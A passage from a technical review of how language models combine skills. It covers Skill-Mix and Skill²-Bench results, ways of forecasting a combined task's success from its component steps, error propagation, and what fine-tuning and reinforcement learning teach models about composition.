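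In one example, the topic was duelling and the skills were self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel", says victory is as certain as an object falling, and reasons that they must be nimble because most renowned duellists are. The answer ended, "Defeat? Only possible due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy." It was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check its answer. When Yu and colleagues tried four-skill questions themselves, they took more than seven minutes per question on average.

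One answer about sewing, for example, had to contain a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). It opened with "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies" and then turned to birdsong, which earned the points for metaphor and red herring. It got no credit for modus ponens because it never said the "if" part was true or drew a conclusion.

### Scores of the 2023 models

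Yu and colleagues also report a stricter version of the test. It gives no credit for a skill if the answer names it, because models sometimes wrote things like "clutch the second sword like a red herring in a debate", which mentions a red herring without using one. It also drops 17 skills that are common in ordinary text. The table gives the share of draws that GPT-4, the grader, gave full marks.

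| Skills (k) | GPT-4, original test | GPT-4, stricter test | GPT-3.5-turbo, stricter test | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0% | – |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | – | – |

On the stricter test, only GPT-4 scored above 6% at k = 3. These scores are now out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the argument that models produce new combinations still rests on them.

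All-or-nothing marking accounts for much of the steep decline. As the number of skills (k) rose from 2 to 6 on the original test, GPT-4's rate of full marks fell from 94% to 29%, but the average share of skills it illustrated correctly fell only from 96% to 84%.

Other benchmarks predicted these results poorly. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard, but on the original test it got full marks on 6% of pairs, compared with LLaMA's 28%. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their models for the leaderboard in ways that weakened general ability with text.

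### How many of the successes were new

A success at k = 5 is more interesting if the model can't have copied the combination from its training data. By the estimate in section 1, which uses the frequencies of skills (p) and topics (q), a combination of five skills appears in the corpus at most 0.068 times on average, and a combination of six at most 0.001 times.

If combinations of five skills appear in the corpus at most 0.068 times each on average, at most 6.8% of them appear at all. Let B be this bound and α the share of combinations on which the model succeeds. Even if the model succeeds on every combination in the corpus, at least 1 − B/α of its successes are new. Yu and colleagues require more than a third to be new, so α must exceed 1.5 × B.

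| | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of combinations in the corpus (B) | 6.8% | 0.10% |
| Score needed (1.5 × B) | 10.2% | 0.15% |
| GPT-4's score on the stricter test | 12% | 8% |
| Share of GPT-4's successes that must be new | 43% | 99% |

GPT-4's margin over the threshold at k = 5 is too small to be strong evidence. The stricter scores appear to come from the original 100 draws, excluding those with a common skill. If skills were drawn at random, about 39 draws would remain at k = 5, so 12% is about five successes, and with one fewer GPT-4 would only match the threshold. The threshold also rises with the size of the training corpus. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) put it at 11% for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens and note that GPT-4 may have trained on more.

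Passage length is another problem, because Yu and colleagues measured p and q on passages of three sentences, but an answer may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6. If frequencies rise in proportion to length, the bounds become about 38% at k = 5 and 3.5% at k = 6. GPT-4's score at k = 5 would then prove nothing, but its 8% at k = 6 would still be well above the bound.

The result at k = 6 is much more robust, although it is based on only about three successes. A single success in the roughly 32 remaining draws would be 3%, twenty times the original threshold. The estimate treats skills as independent, so the bound would be higher if some skills tend to occur together. But for the corpus to contain all of GPT-4's successful combinations, the original bound would have to be about 80 times too low. A tester concerned about larger corpora can also raise k, since each extra skill shrinks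 the bound by a factor of about 70.

### Where the test can mislead

Language models are convenient graders, but they give higher scores to models from their own family. At k = 3 on the original test, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave full marks to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat on 33% of draws and to Mistral-7B on 17%. GPT-4 gave both of them full marks on 0% of draws. Yu and colleagues saw a smaller bias of the same kind among GPT models. This bias doesn't explain GPT-4's lead, because at k = 5 LLaMA-2 gave GPT-4 a higher score (63%) than GPT-4 gave itself.

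Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Five language researchers marked the same five answers, 35 points in all, and the typical spread between them on a point (0.26) was as large as the typical gap between their average and GPT-4's mark. The researchers were stricter than the models about whether a text made sense.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reduces this problem by combining instructions that a program can check, such as staying under 50 words or using the word "therefore". Even these checks needed fixing, as an early audit reversed 8% of their verdicts. Limiting the test to such instructions also makes the skills shallow. Two of the original 24 instructions, to include an analogy and to include a counterargument, were dropped because only a model could judge them. *ConceptMix* (2024), a similar test for image generators, still has a model do the grading but asks it a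 separate question about each requested concept.

Skills can also overlap, which makes k look larger than it is. If one phrase can earn points for two skills, a set of five may really test only four. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) kept only literary and rhetorical skills when it adapted Skill-Mix, because many logical and rhetorical skills overlap.

Skill-Mix's most serious limitation for judging an unfamiliar task, though, is that the prompt names the skills, defines them and gives examples. A good score shows that a model can carry out a combination somebody else has chosen, but not that it could work out which skills a problem needs. The skills in a Skill-Mix answer also don't depend on one another. A metaphor doesn't need the result of a syllogism, for example, whereas in most practical tasks each step uses what earlier steps produced. In terms of a dependency graph, Skill-Mix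 tests whether a model can manage many nodes at once but hardly tests whether it can handle the dependencies between them.

### Scores of 2026 models on connected steps

Skill²-Bench, a successor introduced in August 2026 in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), deals with part of this. It covers 558 skills in nine fields, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. (Sanjeev Arora, a co-author, also worked on the theory of skill emergence and on Skill-Mix.) Each task has two to ten steps. Every step depends on the previous answer and comes from a different field, so a model might derive a quantity, use it to plan a schedule and then use the schedule to find something in a table. The model has to recognise what each step requires, but it doesn't have to divide the task into steps or put them in order.

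The most important comparison is between a model's accuracy on single-skill questions and its accuracy on tasks that combine the same skills. The first two columns of figures average over coding, logic, mathematics, planning and science, and the last covers all nine fields.

| Model | One skill at a time | Same skills in mixed tasks | Overall benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
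| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 27.8% |

The strongest models lose about five percentage points of accuracy when skills are mixed, and the small open model Qwen3-4B loses nearly half of its accuracy. Accuracy drops most on planning, from 88% to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58% to 45% for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5's accuracy on logic barely changes. According to He and colleagues, the most common failure is that a model keeps using the skill and answer format from the previous step when the current step needs something else.

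*Skill entropy* measures how hard it is to move from one particular skill to another. It is a reference model's average accuracy on the two skills separately, divided by its accuracy when one follows the other, with 0.1 added to both figures before dividing. If the model scores 80% and 60% separately but 50% in sequence, skill entropy is (0.7 + 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.33. A value near 1 means that switching barely lowers accuracy. Science questions were among the easier ones in isolation but the hardest to combine with other fields, so a skill's difficulty doesn't predict how hard it is to switch to or from it. The three leading models scored 3 to 5 points lower on tasks with high skill entropy than on those with low skill entropy.

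These scores are averages over steps, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a model completed three-quarters of the tasks. They also aren't comparable with GPT-4's Skill-Mix scores, which come from a different task with stricter grading. Claude Opus 4.7 was the reference model for skill entropy and also graded the open-ended answers, so grader bias remains a concern.

### Learning to combine from examples

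A low score may reflect a lack of practice more than a lack of ability. Zhao and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, two small models that did badly on Skill-Mix. They divided the 101 skills by category, using the 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and holding out the other 48, which include logic, theory of mind and everyday physics.

GPT-4 then wrote the training texts, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those with full marks: 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The texts with two or three skills used only training skills. The single-skill texts also covered the held-out skills, because the experiment tested whether models could combine skills they already knew. "Held out" therefore means that a skill was left out of the combinations used in fine-tuning.

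The next table gives the share of full marks on sets containing only held-out skills. Each cell shows LLaMA first and Mistral second.

| Fine-tuned on | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% / 48% | 4% / 8% | 1% / 1% | 0% / 1% |
| Single skills | 43% / 64% | 5% / 20% | 1% / 5% | 0% / 4% |
| Up to two skills | 75% / 85% | 25% / 37% | 5% / 17% | 2% / 10% |
| Up to three skills | 78% / 86% | 37% / 49% | 9% / 26% | 2% / 13% |

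Practice on sets of two and three skills improved performance on sets of four and five, which neither model had seen in fine-tuning, and the improvement extended to skills from quite different categories. In the single-skill row, which serves as a control, training nearly doubled LLaMA's success on individual held-out skills, from 46% to 87%, but left its score at k = 3 almost unchanged. LLaMA evidently needed examples of combining skills as well as better knowledge of each skill. Mistral gained more from the single-skill texts, perhaps because it was already better at combining skills.

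Richer texts also taught more. LLaMA got full marks on 11% of sets of four after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills. It got 1% after training on some 10,000 texts with one or two. (These figures are for all 101 skills.)

GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the answers, so it might have favored answers in its own style. To check this, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the answers again. Claude's scores were higher overall but showed the same pattern. At k = 3 on all skills, LLaMA rose from 7% to 57% under Claude's grading and from 2% to 33% under GPT-4's.

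Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining. The improvement on held-out skills and larger sets of skills rules out memorisation of particular combinations. But every test used the same kind of prompt, sentence limit and marking scheme as the training, so the models may mainly have learned to pack several devices into a few sentences. The single-skill texts couldn't have taught that ability, which would work for almost any set of language skills but be of little use for, say, turning a calculation into a schedule.

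The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no combined task of another form. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all the skills are closely related, and they didn't repeat the training with different random seeds because of the cost. The models most likely learned something broader than the combinations they practised but narrower than a general ability to combine skills. Training on Skill-Mix and testing on something like Skill²-Bench would be more informative.

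The size of the effect matters to an assessor whichever explanation is right. Fine-tuning on fewer than 14,000 texts raised LLaMA's score at k = 3 from 4% to 37%, so a released model's low score doesn't show how well it could do after a small amount of fine-tuning. A high score may come from training for the test. Yu and colleagues published only 10 of their skills and 10 of their topics to make such training harder, though they estimate that perhaps a thousand prompts would reveal both lists in full.

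### Combining skills that were learned separately

Zhao and colleagues' models learned all their skills in one training run, so the skills could adapt to each other. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught skills separately and combined them afterwards. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. For each skill, they added 20 new tokens to the vocabulary and trained only the numbers for those tokens. Including the tokens in a prompt works rather like naming a technique that the model knows.

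One experiment on Skill-Mix trained separate tokens for modus ponens and statistical syllogism, two skills at which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was poor. Each skill had 300 training examples, which showed it alone or with one or two other skills but never with the other target skill. Tokens for one skill helped only with that skill. When a prompt contained both sets of tokens, the model usually used both skills in one text. This directly demonstrates a novel combination, but the test covered only 50 prompts and one pair of skills, both of them kinds of syllogism.

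Berthon and colleagues also ran a more controlled version with operations on strings of digits. One new operation moves the last digit to the front, and another replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. When the tokens for the replacement operation had been trained on that operation alone, the model succeeded on 36% of tasks that paired it with an operation absent from the tokens' training. It succeeded on 85% when the training had included combinations of up to three operations. As with "jump" in Lake and Baroni's experiments, practicing a skill in varied combinations made it easier to use in new ones.

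A replication from November 2026 found these combinations much more fragile. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested the same two operations, moving a digit and replacing it, in both orders. The correct answer is the same either way, but accuracy was about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other, a gap that an average over the two orders hides.

The replication then extended the experiment to six operations and 27 ordered pairs, on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. One pair moves the first digit to the end and then swaps neighbouring digits, which turns 26647378 into 66473782 and then into 66747328. With both sets of tokens in one prompt, average accuracy was between 1% and 6%, depending on the model. When the testers ran the first operation and then gave its output to the model with the second set of tokens, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Edits to names and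 totals in short records gave much the same result.

Training two skills together solved the problem only for the tokens that had been trained together. On two of the models, median accuracy rose to 98% and 95% when each skill had trained alongside its partners. When the researchers replaced the partners with separately trained tokens for the same operations, accuracy fell to 13% and 0.5%, even though each replacement scored at least 90% on its own. The tokens had apparently adapted to one another rather than to the operations.

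Small sets of trained tokens are an unusual way to store a skill, so these failures may be weak evidence about skills that a large model acquired in ordinary training. Written instructions worked better: with a page of instructions and examples for each edit, the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs that changed different parts of a record. It still had trouble with all six pairs in which the order of the edits affected the answer. If a model fails at a combined task, a tester should therefore try the steps in separate calls, with the intermediate result written out, before concluding that the model can't do the task.

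## Predicting success at a combined task from its parts

Sometimes nobody can run the combined task itself, because it is too long, too expensive or too dangerous. Its parts are usually easier to test, and multiplying their success rates gives a first forecast. The procedure is:

1. Draw the task's dependency graph and count how often it uses each component skill.
2. Measure the model's success rate on each component in a single attempt.
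3. Multiply the rates, once for each use. The result is the *product baseline*.
4. Test the model on some combinations that are safe to run, such as pairs of neighbouring steps. Compare these scores with their own products and adjust the forecast for the gap.

Suppose a task has five steps, with success rates of 95%, 90%, 98%, 85% and 92%. Multiplying these rates gives a forecast of 66% for the whole task. If pairs of steps succeed only 95% as often as this method predicts, and the same loss occurs at each of the four handovers between steps, the forecast falls to 0.655 × 0.95^4, or about 53%.

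With equal success rates at every step, the baseline falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Small errors in measuring a component therefore become large errors in the forecast. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right may have a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If a task uses that skill ten times, the forecast could range from 31% to 82%. Even a model that gets all 100 questions right could have an error rate of 3%, in which case it would complete a 32-step task only 38% of the time.

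### Why steady gains can look like a sudden ability

If five successive models have success rates of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% per step, they succeed at a ten-step task 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 90% of the time. Someone who measured only success on the whole task would see almost none from the first two models and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and colleagues' example of five-token answers uses the same arithmetic.

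Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on 5,000 pictures of shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The pictures covered four of the eight combinations, each of which differed from a small blue triangle in at least two attributes. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but kept favouring red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. Around the fortieth pass, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

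Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, one per attribute, so part of the jump comes from the measure. When they added the probabilities instead, progress looked smooth. The more informative finding is that colour lagged and held back the combination when the other two skills were already good.

They also give a formula for the probability that a model has all n skills a task needs after t training steps. If the model acquires each skill independently with probability p at every step and never forgets one, the probability is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p = 0.05, the chance of having one particular skill passes 50% at step 14, when the chance of having all of a set of ten is only 0.1%. The chance of having the full set passes 50% at step 53 for ten skills and at step 97 for a hundred. Under these simple assumptions, a task that needs a hundred skills takes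 less than twice as long to reach as one that needs ten.

### How the product compares with real scores

The best-known match between product and result comes from Shah and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*. They extracted 114 skills from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and had language models write new questions that each needed two randomly paired skills. Human annotators then checked and often rewrote them, which left 210 questions. A model's score on these was close to the square of its score on MATH:

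| Model | MATH | MATH score squared | Two-skill questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.1% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| MetaMath-70B | 22.9% | 5.2% | 2.4% |

The researchers' explanation is that a MATH score is an average of a model's success rates on single skills, so its success rate on questions that combine two independently chosen skills should be about the square of that average. They suggest that the success rate on questions with k skills might follow the kth power.

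The good match is weaker evidence for the product rule than it looks. MATH questions often already need more than one skill. The annotators also favoured questions that models had got wrong and looked for changes that would make questions harder, so they partly chose how hard the set was. With 210 questions, scores near 50% have a margin of error of about ±7 points. Of the models in the table, only the small DeepSeek model differs from the square by more than that. It was trained on the output of a reasoning model, and Shah and colleagues suggest that such training helps with combining skills.

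Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, ran a cleaner test, because they measured performance on both parts and on the whole. They chained 1,200 pairs of school word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in Scotland. The answer, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in the second problem, which is to find the size of Timothy's. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second ones when given them separately, its baseline for the chained pairs is S₁ × S₂. The *reasoning gap* is its actual score on the pairs minus that baseline.

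Most models scored below the product of their scores on the single problems. In four model families, this gap was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper version as for the expensive one, even when the two had similar scores on single problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got over 80% on MATH but solved fewer than 60% of the chained school problems. These models date from 2024. On Skill²-Bench, the leading models of 2026 lost only about five points when skills were mixed. But that benchmark averages over steps, so even small losses would compound over a long task.

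### Why a model can do worse than the product

Hosseini and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. Some models made mistakes on the first problem because a second one followed it, such as overlooking "each" or "per month". Others solved the first problem but failed the second, which they could solve alone. An unrelated problem earlier in the prompt did little harm to the second answer, so the difficulty lay mainly in using the earlier result.

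Training for a component test can also inflate the combined-task score predicted from it. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on single school problems, its score on those problems rose throughout, but its score on chained problems rose for the first 100 training steps and had dropped by step 400.

More generally, a combined task may give a skill inputs that the component test rarely includes. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input and succeeds on all others. If that kind makes up 1% of the component test, the model scores 99%, and the baseline for ten steps is 0.99^10, or 90%. But if each step of the real task has a 20% chance of producing that kind of input, the model completes all ten steps only 0.8^10, or 11%, of the time.

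He and colleagues turn this into a bound. The chance of failing the combined task is at most C × ε, where ε is the error rate on the component test and C depends on how well that test covers the task. Each kind of situation has a ratio, which is the sum of its probabilities over all the steps divided by its share of the component test. C is the largest of these ratios. If the test matches the task exactly, C is the number of steps, so a ten-step task fails at most 10% of the time when ε is 1%. In the example above, C is (10 × 0.2)/0.01 = 200, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

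The extreme case occurred in branch-merge tasks, where models stayed near the top score on single operations while success on the whole task fell towards zero. A merging step needs several earlier results at once, which tests of isolated operations never require. Testers can reduce this problem by taking component inputs from the model's own runs on similar, harmless tasks.

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent estimate of such failures. They had GPT-5.4 divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps, then tested six models on each step alone and on the whole problem, which they presented with no help, with a list of the steps, or with the list and every intermediate answer. In 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, it could solve every step but not the whole problem, even when given the steps and intermediate answers.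 Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

Those percentages aren't general failure rates, because Wang and colleagues selected problems that a small model had failed in eight attempts although it could solve the steps. They counted a step as solved if the model succeeded once in eight attempts. A model that solves a step 30% of the time would pass that test 94% of the time, but it would get through five such steps in a single attempt only 0.2% of the time, so the product baseline would also predict failure. The final step, which joins the intermediate results, had no separate test because its answer is the answer to the problem, so some failures may be due to the difficulty of that step.

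Wang and colleagues re-examined 18 failures they had judged genuine. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 16 of them at least once with full help, and 5 had faulty reference answers. In one case that is hard to explain away, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given the answers to both steps. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

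### Errors that spread and errors that get repaired

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how mistakes spread in long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a graph and compared it with the steps a model wrote down. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones.

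They distinguished a *local error*, in which the model gets a step wrong despite correct inputs, from a *propagation error*, in which the model does a step correctly but on a wrong input. Propagation errors were usually more common. So the models could often do the individual operations, and counting wrong steps would have exaggerated how many skills they lacked.

These scores are out of date, but the mathematics that accompanies them is still useful. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. If s is the chance of being right after one step, the chance after the next is (1 − ε)s + c(1 − s). Without recovery (c = 0), this is the product baseline. With recovery, the chance of success levels off at c/(c + ε) as the task gets longer. For ε = 5%, success after 32 steps is 19% if c = 0 and 52% if c = 5%.

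Dziri and colleagues treated c, the chance of recovering from an error, as luck and expected it to be tiny, so they predicted that success would fall exponentially towards zero. But c can be much larger for models that check their work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) compared failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes far more than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. When a task allows such repair, multiplying single-step scores can greatly underestimate the chance of success.

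Checking can also make a model's answer worse. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems of adjustable difficulty and found that even the leading reasoning models of that time had near-zero accuracy on the most complex ones. The models often found the right solution early, but some then abandoned it while trying to correct their work. Some failures on complex problems came from a tendency to avoid tedious calculations, which a test of short calculations would not reveal.

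### Successes that come together

Multiplying per-step success rates assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. Suppose the model always succeeds at every step on half of all tasks, but succeeds at each step only 60% of the time on the other half. The average success rate per step is 80%, so multiplying gives a baseline of 11% for ten steps. The actual success rate is just over 50%, because the model completes all of the easier tasks.

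In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 28% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would have solved 93% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but it solved only 40%. It evidently solved some problems most of the time and others hardly ever. An average success rate therefore predicts success on a particular task poorly, and an assessor needs components that resemble that task in difficulty and subject.

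### Long tasks and half-lives

Drawing every step of a long task may be impractical. Kwa and colleagues instead measured the length of software tasks by how long humans need to do them, and defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains the resulting curves of success against task length with a constant failure rate. If each minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of a mistake that ends the attempt, the chance of success at a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This is the product baseline for a task made of very many small, equal steps.

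The formula predicts that a model with a half-life of 60 minutes will succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only at tasks of less than a minute. But Kwa and colleagues reported that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate predicts a factor of about 3. Real success rates start falling earlier than the formula implies and then fall more slowly.

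Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale, κ = 1 means a constant failure rate and a smaller κ means a falling one. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and Ord now thinks that the constant rate is probably wrong. (Kwa and colleagues' factor of 4 to 6 corresponds to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82, which agrees with Hamilton's range.)

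*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that such curves can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. In the example of easy and hard tasks, 20% of attempts fail at the first step, 15% of the remaining ones at the second and about 5% of the remaining ones at the fifth. The overall failure rate declines because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, even though the rate within each task is constant. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If a model does become less likely to fail as it proceeds, a long task is less risky than its early failure rate implies, but if the tasks merely differ, the average curve may be far too optimistic about a hard one.

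Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge that a long, simple task required. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. The researchers also point out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. At a constant 99% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693.

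### Solving something once and solving it every time

A component score can also mislead if it measures the wrong kind of success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. For each family, at least one of five strong models had failed the original question in one of four tries, so the set concentrates by design on models' weaknesses.

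The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in a single try, and within four attempts they succeeded at least once in every family. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. A small error rate is enough to cause a drop of this size, because four independent attempts at 96% to 98% would all succeed only 85% to 92% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

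If we predict success at a whole task by multiplying the success rates of its steps, the right rate for each step depends on whether someone can recognise a mistake before the next step begins. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success per attempt, and all attempts are independent. A single run succeeds 11% of the time, and three complete runs produce at least one success 29% of the time. If a reliable check follows every step and allows up to three tries, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole task 92%. This helps explain how models that still make simple mistakes, such as miscounting coffee mugs, can contribute to very long mathematical proofs, where proof-checking software rejects wrong steps. A failed step is also obvious at once in many other tasks, including some of the multi-step cyber tests that safety assessors use, so a forecast based on single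 attempts would be far too low.

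## Checking whether training taught the model to combine

Multiplying component scores overestimates how well some models will do on a combined task and underestimates others, partly because their developers trained them differently. An assessor who can see a model's training record, or question the developer, should find out how close the training came to task X. The developer may have trained the model only on the component skills of X, on small combinations of them, or on X itself. If the model was trained on X, that is enough to explain its success. It is harder to judge what training on the parts, or on pairs of parts, implies about a larger combination.

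Most of the evidence comes from experiments with reinforcement learning (RL), now a central part of how developers train models for mathematics and coding.

### Whether RL adds anything new

Some researchers doubt that RL teaches a model to do anything it couldn't do before. The best-known version of this argument, by Yue and colleagues (2025), is based on pass@n. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises it as saying that RL-trained models clearly beat the models they started from when each gets one attempt, but often lose that advantage when each gets a great many attempts.

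Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts before RL and on 60% afterwards. Its pass@1 has risen thirtyfold, but with 256 attempts the starting model would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time, so the two models' pass@256 would be almost the same. One view is that RL makes answers the model could already produce more likely. If that is all RL does, an assessor could find everything it might add by sampling the starting model enough times.

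Pass@n is hard to interpret when n is large, though. If a problem has only 11 possible answers, blind guessing gives a pass@32 of 95%. And a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will probably show no success in 1,000, so sampling can't distinguish problems the model can never solve from those it rarely solves. Yuan and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks contain many problems that the starting model can already solve with enough attempts. RL is unlikely to teach a new skill on those problems, and averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a skill that it did teach.

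Another limit is that RL can teach a combined task directly only if the model already succeeds at it sometimes. All the RL experiments in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to the same problem, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts gets at least one success in 57% of groups, while a model that succeeds on 0.1% gets one in fewer than 1% of groups.

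### Practice on separate skills

Sun and colleagues also trained models on the OMEGA problems described in the previous section. For each of seven pairings of mathematical skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on problems that needed one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that needed both. The model improved strongly on each skill, but in almost every pairing it improved only a little on the problems that needed both.

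One of Sun and colleagues' examples combines finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers with factorising a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Besides using both skills, the solver has to realise that a method for whole numbers also works for polynomials. They deliberately chose problems that can't be solved by applying one skill and then the other, so their result is stronger evidence about combinations that need some insight than about chains of steps.

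He and colleagues found much the same with plain chains, where no such insight is needed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting an item in a list, and another on sequences of operations. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10 and the test problems went up to 30. The model that practised single operations got better at them, but its gains on sequences depended on the kind of task:

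- When the sequence repeated one operation, it improved slightly.
- When insertions and deletions alternated at random, it did little or no better than the untrained model. Two models from other families showed the same pattern.
- When the task split into branches that later had to be merged, it improved little, and its accuracy still fell to almost zero as the tasks grew.

The model trained on sequences did much better on all three, although its performance also fell sharply on long branching tasks. It did about as well on single operations as the model trained only on those.

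He and colleagues explain this asymmetry partly with the bound from the previous section, which weakens as tasks get longer and their inputs less like those in practice. In a branching task, several steps may also be ready at once, and the model has to pick one. It never faces that choice when practicing single operations, so even a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee success on whole tasks. Conversely, if a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, the model can't get first steps wrong more often than it gets whole tasks wrong. A model that does well on whole tasks must therefore be good at their first steps, and at single operations that resemble them.

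There may also be a simpler reason. Both models had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences also got more training on the individual operations.

A pilot study of tool use, with requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, showed the same pattern. Training on requests that needed one function call didn't carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several helped with both. The pilot's tasks are closer to what AI agents do, but they called for functions in parallel, so the results are better evidence about issuing several calls than about using the result of one call in the next.

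### Practice on pairs

Yuan and colleagues used invented string functions to test what happens when RL includes small combinations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions separately, by rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on its own correct solutions. The researchers then split the functions into two groups, one for the second stage of training and one for testing, so a model could pass the test only by combining functions it had never practised combining.

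RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on problems with two functions and near zero on problems with three or more. After RL on pairs of functions, accuracy was 64% on new pairs. It also rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, though the model had not trained on either.

RFT on the same pairs did far worse. It reached 15% on new pairs and never passed 2.6% with three functions.

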